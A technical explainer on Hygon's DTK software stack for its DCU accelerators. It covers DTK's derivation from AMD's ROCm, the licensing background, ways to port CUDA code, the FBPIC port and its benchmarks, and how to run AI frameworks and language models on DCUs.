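# Hygon DTK: the ROCm-derived software stack for China's DCU accelerators

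## What DTK is and what it took from AMD

DTK (DCU Toolkit) is the software needed to use the DCU, an accelerator from the Chinese chip designer Hygon (海光信息). Hygon was founded in 2014 and has traded on the Shanghai stock exchange since 2022. It also sells server processors that run the same x86 instructions as Intel's and AMD's. The DCU works alongside the processor and handles tasks that repeat the same few operations across large amounts of data, such as simulating a fluid or training a language model. DTK supplies the DCU's driver, compiler, runtime, libraries and tools. Much of DTK is derived from ROCm, the software AMD publishes for its own graphics processors.

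An accelerator needs such software because ordinary programs cannot use it directly. The operating system has to find the chip, allocate its memory and stop one program from overwriting another's data. A compiler has to turn source code into the chip's own instructions. Most programmers also want to call an existing fast matrix multiplication routine rather than write their own. The layers that do these jobs make up the software stack, and they often determine whether a chip with good specifications is useful to a laboratory with ten years of existing code.

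### CUDA, ROCm, HIP and the DCU

The usual point of comparison is CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary platform for programming its GPUs (graphics processing units). It consists of a dialect of C++, a compiler, a runtime and a large set of libraries. In a CUDA program, ordinary code runs on the server's processor, while functions called kernels run on the GPU, each in many threads at once. The ordinary code reserves GPU memory with `cudaMalloc`, copies data into it with `cudaMemcpy`, launches a kernel and fetches the result.

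ROCm is AMD's largely open-source equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA. Its programming interface, HIP, mirrors CUDA almost function by function, so that `cudaMalloc` becomes `hipMalloc` and `cudaMemcpy` becomes `hipMemcpy`. According to AMD's developer documentation page *ROCm runtimes and compilers*, this close match lets developers move existing CUDA code to AMD hardware. ROCm also includes HIPIFY, which translates CUDA source code into HIP; a compiler that AMD builds on the open-source LLVM project; and ROCr, a lower-level runtime that implements an industry standard called HSA (Heterogeneous System Architecture). The match with CUDA applies only to source code, so developers must recompile a program built for an Nvidia GPU before it will run on AMD hardware.

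Hygon's accelerator, the DCU, is a GPGPU, a GPU for general computation rather than a chip for AI operations alone. 海光信息's *2025年年度报告*, the annual report published in April 2026, expands DCU as "Deep-learning Computing Unit" and defines it as a coprocessor that the company designs on a general GPGPU architecture. Despite its name, the DCU also handles the high-precision arithmetic of scientific computing. An AMD-style software stack suits the chip because programmers address it through kernels and threads, as they do an Nvidia or AMD GPU.

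In the same annual report, Hygon describes DTK as an open software platform for running, compiling, debugging and profiling programs on DCUs, and compares it with CUDA's stack. DAS, Hygon's layer of adapted AI frameworks and inference engines, sits on top of DTK.

### One multiplication, from library to chip

Suppose that a program has to multiply two matrices, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Every entry of the result is a sum of 4,096 products:

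c_ij = a_i1·b_1j + a_i2·b_2j + … + a_in·b_nj, with n = 4,096

There are about 16.8 million such entries, so the job takes roughly 137 billion multiplications and additions (2 × 4,096³). No entry depends on another, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units suits the task.

The program calls `hipblasSgemm`, a function in the hipBLAS library that computes αAB + βC in single precision and stores the result in C. (BLAS is a standard set of linear algebra routines.) hipBLAS passes the request to rocBLAS, which does the arithmetic. rocBLAS contains many ready-made kernels for this operation and selects one to suit the matrix sizes, the number format and the chip.

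The HIP runtime then finds and loads that kernel's machine code for the installed chip. It also sets the launch details, such as the number of threads, their grouping and the addresses of the three matrices. ROCr writes these details as a small packet into a queue that the accelerator can read, and signals that work is waiting.

The compiler has normally finished its work by this time. When the library's developers built rocBLAS, the compiler turned each kernel into machine code for a list of chip targets, with labels such as gfx906, and packed the results into the library. `hipcc`, HIP's compiler command, does the same for a program's own kernels. If the library or program contains no code for the target in the machine, the launch fails even if the source code is correct, so anyone moving software to a DCU will want to check the target early.

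The lowest layer is the kernel driver, where "kernel" means the core of the operating system, not a function that runs on the accelerator. The driver does most of its work before the multiplication starts. After the program opens a device file, the driver sets up the queue, maps the accelerator's memory and isolates the program from others. Launch packets then reach the chip without passing through the driver, which avoids a delay on every launch. The accelerator runs the threads in groups of 64, called wavefronts, and writes C to its own memory. The program then copies C back from there.

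ROCm works this way on an AMD GPU, and DTK keeps the same arrangement and most of the names. The main libraries correspond to Nvidia's as follows.

| Task | CUDA library | DTK counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication and other dense linear algebra | cuBLAS | rocBLAS, or hipBLAS as the portable interface |
| Neural-network operations such as convolution | cuDNN | MIOpen |
| Data exchange among several accelerators | NCCL | RCCL |
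| Fast Fourier transforms | cuFFT | rocFFT |

Every name in the right-hand column comes from AMD. Hygon has a practical reason to keep them, since developers compile and link ROCm software against libraries with these names. The names are therefore good evidence that DTK kept ROCm's interface, but weaker evidence that it kept the code behind it, because Hygon could rewrite every kernel inside rocBLAS without changing the function names. It would have good reason to rewrite some of them, as kernels that AMD tuned for its own GPUs may not be the fastest on a DCU.

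### Traces of ROCm in working installations

*基于 DCU 的 OpenMP Offload 多卡编程实践*, a guide by 张 from the supercomputing centre of the University of Science and Technology of China, shows how to spread a calculation over several DCUs with OpenMP, a standard in which the programmer marks loops for the accelerator instead of writing kernels. To compile the example, which multiplies an array by a number, the reader loads a software module with the path `compiler/rocm/dtk-22.10.1`, so the computing centre files DTK under ROCm. The reader then runs the compiler, `hipcc`, with the platform set to `amdgcn-amd-amdhsa` and the chip target set to gfx906. The platform name stands for AMD's GPU instruction family, AMD as vendor and AMD's HSA runtime.

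The gfx906 label is the most telling detail, because developers can keep a library's name through a complete rewrite, but a compiler target determines the machine instructions the chip has to execute. AMD uses gfx906 for Vega 20, the chip in its Radeon Instinct MI50 and MI60 accelerators of 2018. DTK 22.10.1 was therefore producing code in an AMD instruction set, and the DCU was running it. The DCU is not necessarily a copy of Vega 20, since two chips can accept the same instructions and differ a great deal inside, as Intel's and AMD's processors have for decades.

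Lower in the stack, the driver also uses AMD's names. *异构计算卡DCU平台部署qwen2.5-instruct-7B*, a user's post on the Chinese developer site CSDN, describes how to run the language model Qwen2.5 on a server with eight K100 DCUs. The server's driver version is `rock-5.2.0-5.16.29-V01.13`. ROCK is AMD's name for the ROCm kernel driver, and 5.2.0 matches a ROCm release from mid-2022. The model runs in a container, an isolated software environment, which needs access to `/dev/kfd`, the device file through which AMD's driver accepts computing work.

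The container also needs a directory, `/opt/hyhal`, which has no counterpart in a standard ROCm installation. The name looks like an abbreviation of "Hygon hardware abstraction layer". If so, Hygon has put its own code there, between the borrowed upper layers and the chip. The post also shows that the layers' versions don't have to match, since the server lists DTK 23.10.1 while the container image is labeled DTK 24.04.1.

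It is harder to establish how far DTK has drifted from ROCm since then, because DTK's version numbers follow the year and month and can't be compared directly with ROCm's. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, so the driver in the post carried a ROCm version number at least two years old when the poster used it. By August 2026, AMD was listing HIP 10.0.0 and LLVM 24.0.0. But a single user's server may lag behind what Hygon offers, and Hygon can adopt newer ROCm components individually without changing the driver's ROCm version number.

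AMD's own priorities make DTK and ROCm diverge. AMD stopped adding features and optimisations for gfx906 after ROCm 5.7, in 2023, so any later improvements for DCUs with that target had to come from Hygon or volunteers. A DCU with a new target would need compiler support that AMD has no reason to write. A guide for DTK 22.10.1 mentions gfx906, but that target may not fit every DCU. Developers can find the correct target to compile for with ROCm's `rocminfo` tool, which prints the target of each card in the machine.

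### What AMD licensed and what anyone may copy

Hygon did not need a deal with AMD to build DTK from ROCm. HIP, rocBLAS and MIOpen are under the MIT licence, the compiler is under LLVM's version of the Apache 2.0 licence, and most of the rest of ROCm has similarly permissive terms. These licences let anyone copy, change and sell the code without publishing the changes, as long as the copyright and licence notices stay in place. The Linux kernel's GPL licence is stricter, since anyone who distributes a modified kernel must provide the source, but most of AMD's driver files can also be reused on MIT terms. ROCm's open-source licences do not give any right to AMD's chip designs.

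In 2016 AMD licensed its Zen processor technology to two joint ventures in Chengdu, and Hygon's first server processors came out of that agreement. In a reply to questions from the Shanghai exchange before Hygon's listing, 海光信息 (2022) put AMD's stake at 51% in 海光微电子, the production centre, and 30% in 海光集成, which sells the chips. AMD was to receive a one-off fee for its intellectual property, a royalty on sales, and a share of the profits.

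Although the deal is best known for the processors, Hygon refers to "CPU and GPU licence fees" when it explains the ventures' profit split in the same reply. The fees were $71 million for the production company and $309 million for the sales company, and the ventures divide gross profit in the same ratio, 1 to 4.35. DCU sales, which began in the second half of 2021, also went through this arrangement, with the production company receiving about 65% of the sales company's DCU revenue.

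AMD therefore licensed GPU technology to the ventures, and the DCU was one of their products. The fee figures do not separate the GPU from the processor, and the passage does not name a GPU or specify whether the ventures received a complete design, some building blocks or only the right to use certain patents. Vega 20 is the obvious candidate because of the gfx906 target. The dates also fit, since *海光信息（688041）*, a brokerage report (方, 2025), puts the start of design work on the first DCU in 2018, the year AMD launched Vega 20. This is still an inference, and confirming that Hygon licensed Vega 20 would require a document that names it.

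On 24 June 2019, the US Commerce Department put Hygon on its Entity List, which meant American suppliers needed a government licence to provide it with controlled goods and technology. Hygon told investors in its share-listing announcement, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (海光信息, 2022), that AMD had stopped its technical services after the decision and that Hygon had developed later products by itself. Being on the Entity List also complicated Hygon's chip manufacturing and its purchases of design software and ready-made circuit blocks. Hygon kept its AMD licence and reported no restriction so far on its use of the technology it already had, but warned that losing that right would seriously damage the business.

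According to that warning, Hygon's technology originates in AMD's licence. Hygon also licenses the intellectual property it derives from AMD's technology back to AMD, although it thought AMD was unlikely to use it because the two companies' designs had already diverged. Hygon was still on the Entity List when it wrote its 2025 annual report.

The Entity List has mattered less for DTK than for the chip. US export rules generally do not cover software already published for anyone to download, so Hygon could keep taking code from each ROCm release, though it could no longer count on AMD's engineers to help make that code work.

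### The DCU generations

Hygon calls its DCU generations Shensuan (深算, roughly "deep computing"). Shensuan-1 reached customers in the second half of 2021. 李, a brokerage analyst writing in August 2024, says Shensuan-2 was released in the second half of 2023. By December 2025, according to 方, Shensuan-3 was on the market and Shensuan-4 was in development. Hygon groups the products as its 8000 series, but users mostly encounter them by card name, such as the Z100 with 32 gigabytes of memory and the K100 with 64.

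Since June 2019 Hygon has had to bring these chips to market without AMD's technical support, and each new chip has needed work on the compiler, driver and libraries.

### How far DTK is "self-developed"

In its 2025 annual report, Hygon (海光信息) describes DTK as self-developed (自主研发). It defines DTK by comparison with CUDA and doesn't mention AMD or ROCm in the definition. Elsewhere in the report, it refers to a "CUDA-like" environment. The analyst Li (李), by contrast, called the DCU compatible with the ROCm ecosystem.

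"A version of ROCm that Hygon maintains separately" would be a fairer description of DTK than "self-developed", at least for releases 22.10 to 24.04. The evidence is against Hygon having written the stack from the beginning, because a compiler that targets `amdgcn-amd-amdhsa`, a driver with ROCK in its version string and a device file called `/dev/kfd` would not all be there by coincidence. "Self-developed" is believable if it means that Hygon's engineers maintain DTK, adapt it to new DCUs and decide what goes into it. AMD was not going to do that work after 2019, and Hygon has the staff for it, with 2,766 people in research and development across processors and DCUs at the end of 2025.

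For a Chinese ministry worried about foreign control, the licences offer some reassurance, because AMD has no practical way to withdraw code that Hygon has already copied. The greater risk is in the future, because Hygon would have to develop its own replacement for anything AMD stopped publishing. For a programmer moving a CUDA application to a DCU, the AMD ancestry mostly helps. Many projects already have a ROCm version, which is usually a better starting point than the CUDA original.

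## Moving a CUDA program to a DCU

Developers can move a CUDA-only program to a DCU in three ways. The easiest is to compile the CUDA source directly with DTK's GPUFusion tool. If that fails, or if they want code they can tune for the DCU, they can translate the source into HIP with HIPIFY and recompile it. Rewriting the kernels by hand takes the most work and makes sense mainly when the program has no C++ kernels to translate or when the translated ones run too slowly.

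### Compiling the CUDA source directly

With GPUFusion, developers keep one set of C or C++ source files. Nvidia's compiler turns them into a program for Nvidia GPUs, and DTK's compiler turns the same files into a separate program for DCUs, which uses DTK's mathematical libraries instead of Nvidia's. GPUFusion also works with CMake, a common tool for building programs, so the project's build files can stay as they are. GPUFusion suits a team that still develops for Nvidia hardware and doesn't want to maintain a second copy of its code.

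Sugon (曙光信息), a server maker and Hygon's largest shareholder, has made the most specific claim about DTK's compatibility with CUDA. In its August 2024 conference slides, *基于国产加速卡的科学大模型研究与实践*, Sugon said that DTK was compatible with the CUDA 10.2 and 11.8 interfaces and could compile code for them directly. It listed 18 applications that had compiled and passed testing, including the molecular dynamics packages GROMACS, Amber and NAMD and the machine-learning library XGBoost.

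The list has some value because it includes large programs with many users, but it omits program versions, test descriptions and speeds. Three entries name only an organisation, such as Sinopec's Shengli oilfield, so outsiders could not repeat those tests.

The CUDA versions were also old. Nvidia released 11.8 in October 2022 and had reached 13.4 by September 2026, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support*. Hygon has also updated DTK, and *HaiGuang Information releases the annual version of DCU software stack* (2026) reports that it announced an annual release of its DCU software in April 2026. However, its recent compatibility claims are vaguer than Sugon's. 海光信息's annual report uses the wording "CUDA-like", and a newspaper report, *全国高校首个GPGPU千卡集群即将落地* (叶, 2026), gives Hygon's position as compatibility "at the function level", enough to let research code run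 without major changes. The current DTK may well accept something newer than 11.8, but neither description gives a CUDA version that a developer could rely on.

Alibaba's documentation is more precise about its own accelerator, the PPU, which has a separate software stack. Alibaba Cloud states that the PPU compiler supports CUDA versions up to 12.9, and lists the versions of ordinary C++ compilers that work with it. A developer can use this information to check in a few minutes whether a project is compatible.

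Direct compilation hasn't replaced explicit porting to HIP either. In April 2026, the developers of PaddlePaddle, a Chinese deep-learning framework, accepted a code change that maps CUDA calls to their HIP equivalents, *Adapt cuda native APIs to hip native APIs for DCU support* (youge325, 2026). This is only weak evidence against GPUFusion, since a project may have other reasons to prefer HIP.

### Translating to HIP

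HIPIFY comes in two forms. `hipify-perl` finds and replaces CUDA names by pattern matching and doesn't need a CUDA installation. `hipify-clang` parses the program as a compiler would, so it handles complicated code better, but it needs the CUDA headers and source that already compiles.

For simple code, either tool mostly changes names. These lines copy an array to the accelerator, multiply every entry by two and wait for the result:

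| CUDA | HIP |
|---|---|
| `#include <cuda_runtime.h>` | `#include <hip/hip_runtime.h>` |
| `cudaMalloc(&d_x, bytes);` | `hipMalloc(&d_x, bytes);` |
| `cudaMemcpy(d_x, x, bytes, cudaMemcpyHostToDevice);` | `hipMemcpy(d_x, x, bytes, hipMemcpyHostToDevice);` |
| `scale<<<blocks, 256>>>(d_x, 2.0f, n);` | `scale<<<blocks, 256>>>(d_x, 2.0f, n);` |
| `cudaDeviceSynchronize();` | `hipDeviceSynchronize();` |

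The kernel is identical in both versions:

```cpp
__global__ void scale(float *x, float a, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) x[i] = a * x[i];
}
```

Each thread computes its own position `i` and handles one number. For a million numbers, the program launches 3,907 blocks of 256 threads. An Nvidia GPU runs each block as eight warps of 32 threads, while a DCU runs it as four wavefronts of 64. Both give the same result because no thread depends on another.

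Translation suits a program made up mostly of standard calls like these, especially if the team is willing to maintain the HIP version. HIP code can also run on Nvidia GPUs, so some teams may be able to drop the CUDA original. The work can still be substantial. In slides from August 2025, Hygon said it had helped to port QUDA, GWU-Code and other programs for lattice QCD, a way of calculating the forces between quarks. The ports came to more than 200,000 lines of code, and the team tested one of the algorithms on 1,024 DCUs. Hygon didn't say what share of the code engineers had to change by hand, which would be the most useful figure for planning another port.

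### Where source compatibility ends

Like ROCm itself, GPUFusion and HIPIFY offer source compatibility with CUDA but not binary compatibility, so a compiled CUDA program cannot run on a DCU unchanged. According to NVIDIA's documentation, its compiler, `nvcc`, separates the GPU functions from the ordinary C++ code, compiles them with NVIDIA's proprietary tools and embeds the result in the program. A DCU cannot execute those embedded instructions. Some software translates compiled CUDA programs for other chips, but it raises both legal and technical problems.

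If a program depends on a CUDA library whose supplier provides only the compiled file, it won't run on a DCU even after the developer translates everything else. The supplier has to build a DCU version of the library, or the developer has to find a replacement.

Even with all the source available, a program may call CUDA functions that DTK lacks. A recent example is CUDA Tile, which Nvidia introduced in CUDA 13.1 and extended to C++ in 13.3. Programmers describe operations on blocks of an array, and Nvidia's software decides how to divide the work among threads and use the chip's matrix units. Code written this way moves easily between generations of Nvidia GPUs. To support CUDA Tile on a DCU, Hygon would need to add a layer to its compiler, because renaming functions wouldn't be enough.

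Some kernels also contain passages in PTX, Nvidia's low-level assembly language, usually because a programmer wanted an instruction that C++ doesn't expose. HIPIFY has no general way to translate these passages, so someone has to work out what each one does and replace it with ordinary C++ or a DCU equivalent.

Missing functions and PTX normally stop the compiler, so the developer at least finds out. Assumptions about warp size are more dangerous because the code may compile, run and give a wrong answer. Threads in the same warp can pass values directly to one another, and programmers often use this to add numbers quickly:

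```cpp
for (int offset = 16; offset > 0; offset /= 2)
    v += __shfl_down(v, offset);
```

In each round, a thread adds the value held by the thread `offset` places ahead. After five rounds, the first thread has the sum of 32 values, which covers a full Nvidia warp but only half of a DCU wavefront. If all 64 threads start with the value 1 and only the first thread reports its total, the program gets 32 instead of 64. Starting the loop at half the actual wavefront size fixes the bug. A similar bug appears when a program records one yes-or-no answer per thread in a 32-bit number, which has no room for the other 32 threads.

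Some Python programs have no CUDA C++ source to translate. The programmer writes kernels in Python, and a tool such as Numba generates Nvidia code from them while the program runs. Porting these programs depends on whether the tool can generate code for a DCU.

### Rewriting the kernels of FBPIC

FBPIC, a Python program for simulating plasma, had this problem. Physicists use it to study laser-wakefield acceleration, in which a laser pulse travels through a plasma and electrons gain energy from the wave behind it. The program tracks many particles moving through electric and magnetic fields stored on a grid. In each step, it reads the fields at each particle's position, moves the particle, adds its charge and current to the grid, and updates the fields.

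*A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend for Fourier-Bessel Particle-in-Cell Simulations* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a port of FBPIC to Hygon's BW1000 DCU using DTK 25.04. The original program used Numba to compile Python kernels to PTX. This approach wasn't available on a DCU because Numba's developers had stopped maintaining its ROCm support as of version 0.54.0. An earlier experiment on an AMD MI250X used a simpler fix, a Numba extension that presents HIP as CUDA, but some functions didn't work and the program ran slower than expected.

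The team therefore rewrote the demanding kernels in C/C++, using only features that CUDA and HIP share. They launched the kernels through CuPy, a Python library for GPU arrays. Its `RawKernel` function compiles a kernel the first time the program needs it and stores the result for reuse. CuPy calls Nvidia's compiler on an Nvidia machine and the HIP compiler on a DCU machine, while the Python code that launches the kernel stays the same. Physicists could keep their input scripts with little or no change. However, CuPy's ROCm support is still experimental.

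#### Checking the physics

Fan and colleagues first simulated a weak laser pulse passing through a plasma, a case with a known mathematical solution. They compared the original program on an Nvidia V100 with the rewritten one on the same V100 and on the DCU. The largest errors in the field along the laser's path were 7.408%, 7.409% and 7.410%, under the benchmark's limit of 8%. For the field pointing outwards from that path, all three errors were about 6.5%, against a limit of 11%.

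The large errors come from the simulation method and were there before the port. A direct comparison with the original program's output is more sensitive, and it showed DCU differences of about 0.0008% for the first field and 0.0125% for the second. In a harder test with an intense laser, the difference in the laser's own field was 0.049% on the DCU and 0.052% for the rewritten program on the V100. Because the V100 difference is about the same size, most of the difference probably comes from the new kernels, not from the DCU or DTK. Small differences are normal when many threads add to the same grid point, because the order of the additions affects the rounding.

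#### Tuning for the DCU

The translated kernels ran correctly but still needed tuning for speed. The team tried different block sizes and shapes for 11 representative kernels, mostly between 128 and 512 threads. Multiples of 64 fill whole wavefronts, but larger blocks can be slower because their threads share a limited number of registers, the chip's fastest storage. For some kernels the choice hardly mattered, while for one the worst setting took 3.49 times as long as the best. Using the best setting for each kernel cut the average time per simulation step from 149.2 to 112.9 milliseconds, a 24% reduction with no change to the calculation.

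The team also tried sorting an index of the particles, which moves much less data than sorting the particles themselves. But the total time per step stayed about the same, because building the index and using it to look up particles took about as much time as the faster sort saved.

### How fast the ported program runs

The FBPIC port allows an unusually careful comparison, since Fan and colleagues ran the same rewritten program on both chips. Times are in milliseconds per step:

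| Grid size | Original, V100 | Rewritten, V100 | Rewritten, BW1000 | DCU speed relative to V100, rewritten program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2452 × 512 | 216 | 164 | 112 | 1.46 |
| 1226 × 512 | 157 | 109 | 90 | 1.21 |
| 1226 × 256 | 80 | 52 | 50 | 1.04 |

On the largest grid, the rewritten program on the DCU is 1.93 times as fast as the original program, but much of that speedup comes from the rewrite, which also made the program faster on the V100.

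The DCU's lead is much smaller than its specifications suggest. The BW1000's peak rate for double-precision (FP64) arithmetic is 30 trillion operations per second, 4.3 times the V100's 7 trillion, and its memory bandwidth is twice the V100's. The lead also shrinks on smaller problems. When the grid's length was halved, the V100's run time fell by a third but the DCU's fell by only a fifth, which suggests that the DCU is harder to keep fully used or has more fixed overhead.

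These timings can't show how much of the gap comes from DTK and how much from the chip. FBPIC spends much of its time on scattered memory accesses and on additions that have to wait for one another, and peak arithmetic and bandwidth figures are a poor guide to the speed of either. The chips also differ in their caches and registers. The team tuned block sizes on the DCU, so the V100 might have run faster with its own tuning. Measuring DTK's efficiency would require comparing the performance of individual kernels with what the DCU can sustain in practice, or running two software stacks on the same card.

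#### Several DCUs

Adding DCUs sped up the simulation only up to a point. When Fan and colleagues divided a fixed simulation among them, a step took 177 milliseconds on one DCU, 122 on two, 94 on four and 188 on eight. These times are not comparable with those in the table because the solver setting was different.

The jobs on two and four DCUs each ran on a single server, while the job on eight DCUs used two servers. With more DCUs, each one had fewer particles to process but still exchanged the same amount of data with each neighbour. Communication routines took up 20% of the running time on two DCUs and 53% on eight. The measurements don't show how much of that time was due to slow transfer between the servers and how much to DCUs waiting for each other.

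Keeping the amount of work per DCU fixed as DCUs were added didn't solve the problem. Efficiency was 68% on four DCUs and 35.5% on eight. This is probably not a general limit of DCUs, because Hygon reports about 88% efficiency on eight DCUs for chromaxx, a lattice QCD program, also with a fixed amount of work per DCU. However, that is the chip maker's own figure, and Hygon doesn't specify whether the eight DCUs shared a server.

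#### Comparisons with the A100 and A800

The other direct comparisons with Nvidia come from companies that profit from DCU sales. In its 2024 slides, Sugon compared an unnamed DCU with the A800, the version of Nvidia's A100 made for China under US export limits. The test used DeePMD, a program that calculates the forces between atoms with a neural network. In one customer's case, the DCU took 2.67 seconds and the A800 took 3.10. In another, the DCU took 2.70 seconds and the A800 took 1.78, so the DCU ran at about two-thirds of the A800's speed. Sugon had optimised the program with the customer and didn't say whether the A800 version was optimised as much.

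Hygon's own 2025 figures are less flattering, which makes them somewhat more believable. The company timed the training of PtychoNN, a neural network that reconstructs X-ray images, for software used at a Beijing synchrotron to inspect chips. The DCU ran 12 iterations per second and the A100 ran 18. Hygon reported utilisation of over 90% for the DCU and 60% for the A100, which means the DCU was already nearly full while the faster A100 had capacity to spare.

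Fan and colleagues work mostly at Zhengzhou University and its supercomputing centre. They don't sell accelerators, though they have an interest in their port doing well. Their result deserves more weight than the vendors' because they describe the grids, software versions and timing method. None of the three comparisons uses an Nvidia design newer than the A100's, which dates from 2020.

### Checking that a port is finished

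A ported program can compile and pass its tests while still depending on an Nvidia library or not using the DCU at all. To catch leftover Nvidia libraries, the developer should do a clean build on a machine without CUDA, for the chip target that `rocminfo` reports. The developer should then watch the DCU's utilisation during a run, because some programs fall back to the CPU when they can't find a GPU and give correct answers very slowly.

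The developer needs to choose a tolerance before comparing the port's results with those of the CUDA version. If a mathematical solution exists, the port should match it as closely as the CUDA version does. Otherwise, the developer can run the CUDA version several times to see how much its output varies, and differences well beyond that need an explanation. The test cases should include array sizes that aren't multiples of 64, because these tend to expose mistakes about wavefronts. For simulations that magnify tiny rounding differences, the developer should compare averages or conserved quantities, such as total energy, because the paths of individual particles will diverge from those in the CUDA version even if the port is correct.

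Timing should cover the whole application but leave out the first steps, when the program may still be compiling kernels. Fan and colleagues, in their tests on several DCUs, discarded the first 20 steps, measured the next 500 and used the time of the slowest process. The port should be compared with the best available CUDA version, tuned for its own hardware. A job that needs two servers should be tested on two servers, because FBPIC would have looked successful if it had been tested only on four DCUs.

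When a new version of the original program is released, the team should also be able to bring in the new source, rebuild it with the DTK version installed on the production machine and pass the same tests without repeating the manual porting work.

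## Running AI frameworks and language models on DCUs

Most people who run AI models on a DCU never write or translate a line of HIP. They write Python for a framework such as PyTorch, which supplies the array operations that neural networks need, and rely on Hygon's port of that framework. An ordinary PyTorch script sends its work to an Nvidia GPU by naming the device "cuda". PyTorch's developers kept that name in their version for AMD GPUs so that existing scripts would still run, and the DCU version inherits it:

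```python
import torch
print(torch.cuda.is_available())   # True on a working DCU
print(torch.version.hip)           # a version number; None in an Nvidia build
x = torch.randn(4096, 4096, device="cuda")
y = x @ x
```

The last line is a matrix multiplication, which PyTorch runs using DTK's libraries. Similarly, a script that specifies Nvidia's NCCL for communication between cards uses RCCL instead.

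*曙光超算互联网平台SCNet之国产异构加速卡DCU*, a 2024 user's guide to renting DCUs on Sugon's SCNet platform, shows PyTorch's availability check returning `True`. The guide warns that a PyTorch build without DCU support gives no acceleration. Even with the right build, `True` only means that PyTorch has found a device. A script can still fail if it loads an extension compiled for CUDA or calls an Nvidia monitoring tool.

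### What DAS adds to DTK

The lowest layer of DAS, Hygon's AI software, consists of fused operators, which do several steps of a calculation in one kernel. They reduce memory use in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to earlier ones. A simple implementation compares every token with every other and stores the full table of results in memory. For 32,768 tokens, the table holds about 1.07 billion numbers, or 2.1 gigabytes at 16 bits each, for each attention head. A fused kernel processes the comparisons in small blocks and never stores the full table.

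Other kernels come from compilers such as Triton, which compiles kernels written in Python into machine code for the installed chip. Inference engines contain many Triton kernels, so a working Triton compiler for DCUs saves Hygon from porting each one by hand, although a kernel tuned for an Nvidia GPU may run slowly at first.

The frameworks PyTorch, Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Google's JAX come next. Above them are inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which serve a trained model to many users at once. An engine processes the whole prompt, then generates the answer one token at a time. It keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache and groups requests from different users to keep the accelerator busy.

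Each layer depends on the ones below, so a DAS package works only with certain DTK releases. Hygon's packages normally carry labels such as `das` and `dtk2404` after the version number, which help users distinguish them from ordinary packages.

### Main code or a separate build

A framework can support DCUs in its main code, or Hygon can maintain a modified copy. If the DCU code is in the main code, the framework's developers see it whenever they change something nearby, and new releases should include it. Maintaining a separate copy means Hygon has to carry its changes over to each release, and users have to wait for the updated copy.

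PaddlePaddle has gone furthest towards supporting DCUs in its main code. Its developers added DCUs to the daily releases with version 3.0 Beta, according to PaddlePaddle's *3.0 Beta Release Note*. They merged a CUDA-to-HIP change, GitHub pull request 78595, three days after youge325 submitted it in April 2026. However, youge325 had left the change's unit tests out of the build until the developers accepted another change, so the code entered the main branch before its tests ran there.

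Support in a framework's main code doesn't guarantee a working installation either. In March 2024, a week after PaddlePaddle (2024) merged a DCU fix into version 2.6, a user reported that 2.6 crashed during compilation in a container made for DTK 23.10. The supported cards also vary within the project. PaddlePaddle's installation guide for its PaddleX toolkit covers the Z100 series, while PaddleNLP, its language-model library, has instructions for running Llama 2 7B on the K100 AI. The development containers in both guides include DTK but not PaddlePaddle, which users must install separately.

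PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang support AMD GPUs in their main code through ROCm, which gives Hygon a base. But their standard ROCm packages contain kernels for AMD's chip targets, and newer DCUs have their own targets. The DCU installations that users and researchers describe rely on separate builds. One user used a custom container for vLLM, and a research team in 2026 started from a manufacturer's modified copy of SGLang. There is no clear sign that any of the three projects has accepted DCU-specific code, though much of the code they accept for AMD probably helps Hygon too.

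### Serving an open-weight model

Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba with about 7.6 billion parameters, makes a good first test because it fits on one card. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take about 15 gigabytes. The KV cache takes another 57 kilobytes per token, or 1.9 gigabytes for a conversation of 32,768 tokens. A 64-gigabyte card can therefore hold the model and many long conversations.

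The driver is the first thing to check, because a container includes its own DTK, Python and framework but uses the server's driver. Alibaba Cloud's *Release notes for DTK images* (2025), for example, pairs a container holding DTK 24.04.1 and Python 3.10.13 with DTK driver 24.04. For the K100 AI, PaddleNLP specifies driver 6.2.17a and DTK 24.04 or later. Some mismatches are harmless, such as the one reported in *异构计算卡DCU平台部署qwen2.5-instruct-7B* when serving Qwen2.5, but a published pairing is safer.

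That user took a prebuilt container with vLLM 0.5.0. The main parts of the launch command look like this, with the paths and image name changed:

```bash
docker run -it --group-add video --shm-size=256G \
  --device=/dev/dri --device=/dev/kfd \
  -v /data/models:/models -v /opt/hyhal:/opt/hyhal \
  IMAGE_NAME bash
```

The two `--device` options give the container access to the card, and the `-v` options mount the model files and Hygon's directory from the server. `--shm-size` sets how much memory processes in the container can share, which matters when a model runs on several cards.

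Inside the container, the user should run the short PyTorch test above before loading the model, and watch the card's load with `hy-smi`, or `rocm-smi` on older installations. The user in the post then installed Xinference, a program for managing model servers, and launched Qwen2.5 on four cards. The weights would have fit on one card, so a first attempt can use just one and avoid possible faults in communication between cards.

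Accuracy needs checking before speed, because a faulty kernel can produce fluent text that is slightly worse than it should be. The best check is to feed identical prompts to the DCU and to a trusted installation, then compare the scores each assigns to possible next tokens. *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (Chen, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a first check that takes less compute. Its system, MetaInfer, uses AI agents to port models to new hardware. It tests one or a few layers of the model on a single card against stored reference results, then moves to several cards and finally to the full service. If the outputs differ, testing only a few layers also narrows down the fault's location.

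Measuring speed takes at least two numbers: the time to the first token, which depends mostly on processing the prompt, and the time for each token after that. The second has a rough lower limit, because the card has to read all 15 gigabytes of weights to generate one token for one user. A K100 AI reads at most 896 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 17 milliseconds, and the card cannot exceed about 59 tokens per second at this precision without special techniques. A result of 50 would be excellent, while 10 would suggest a software problem. Serving several users at once raises the total tokens per second, since they share each read of the weights.

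### Common failures

The most common trap is probably an ordinary `pip install`. If a new package requires a different PyTorch version, pip may replace the DCU build with the standard one, which is for Nvidia GPUs. The availability check then returns `False`. The SCNet guide recommends the `--no-deps` option, which installs a package without its dependencies. The user must then install any missing ones by hand, preferably from the platform's folder of packages built for that DTK release. Printing the PyTorch version before and after every installation catches the problem early.

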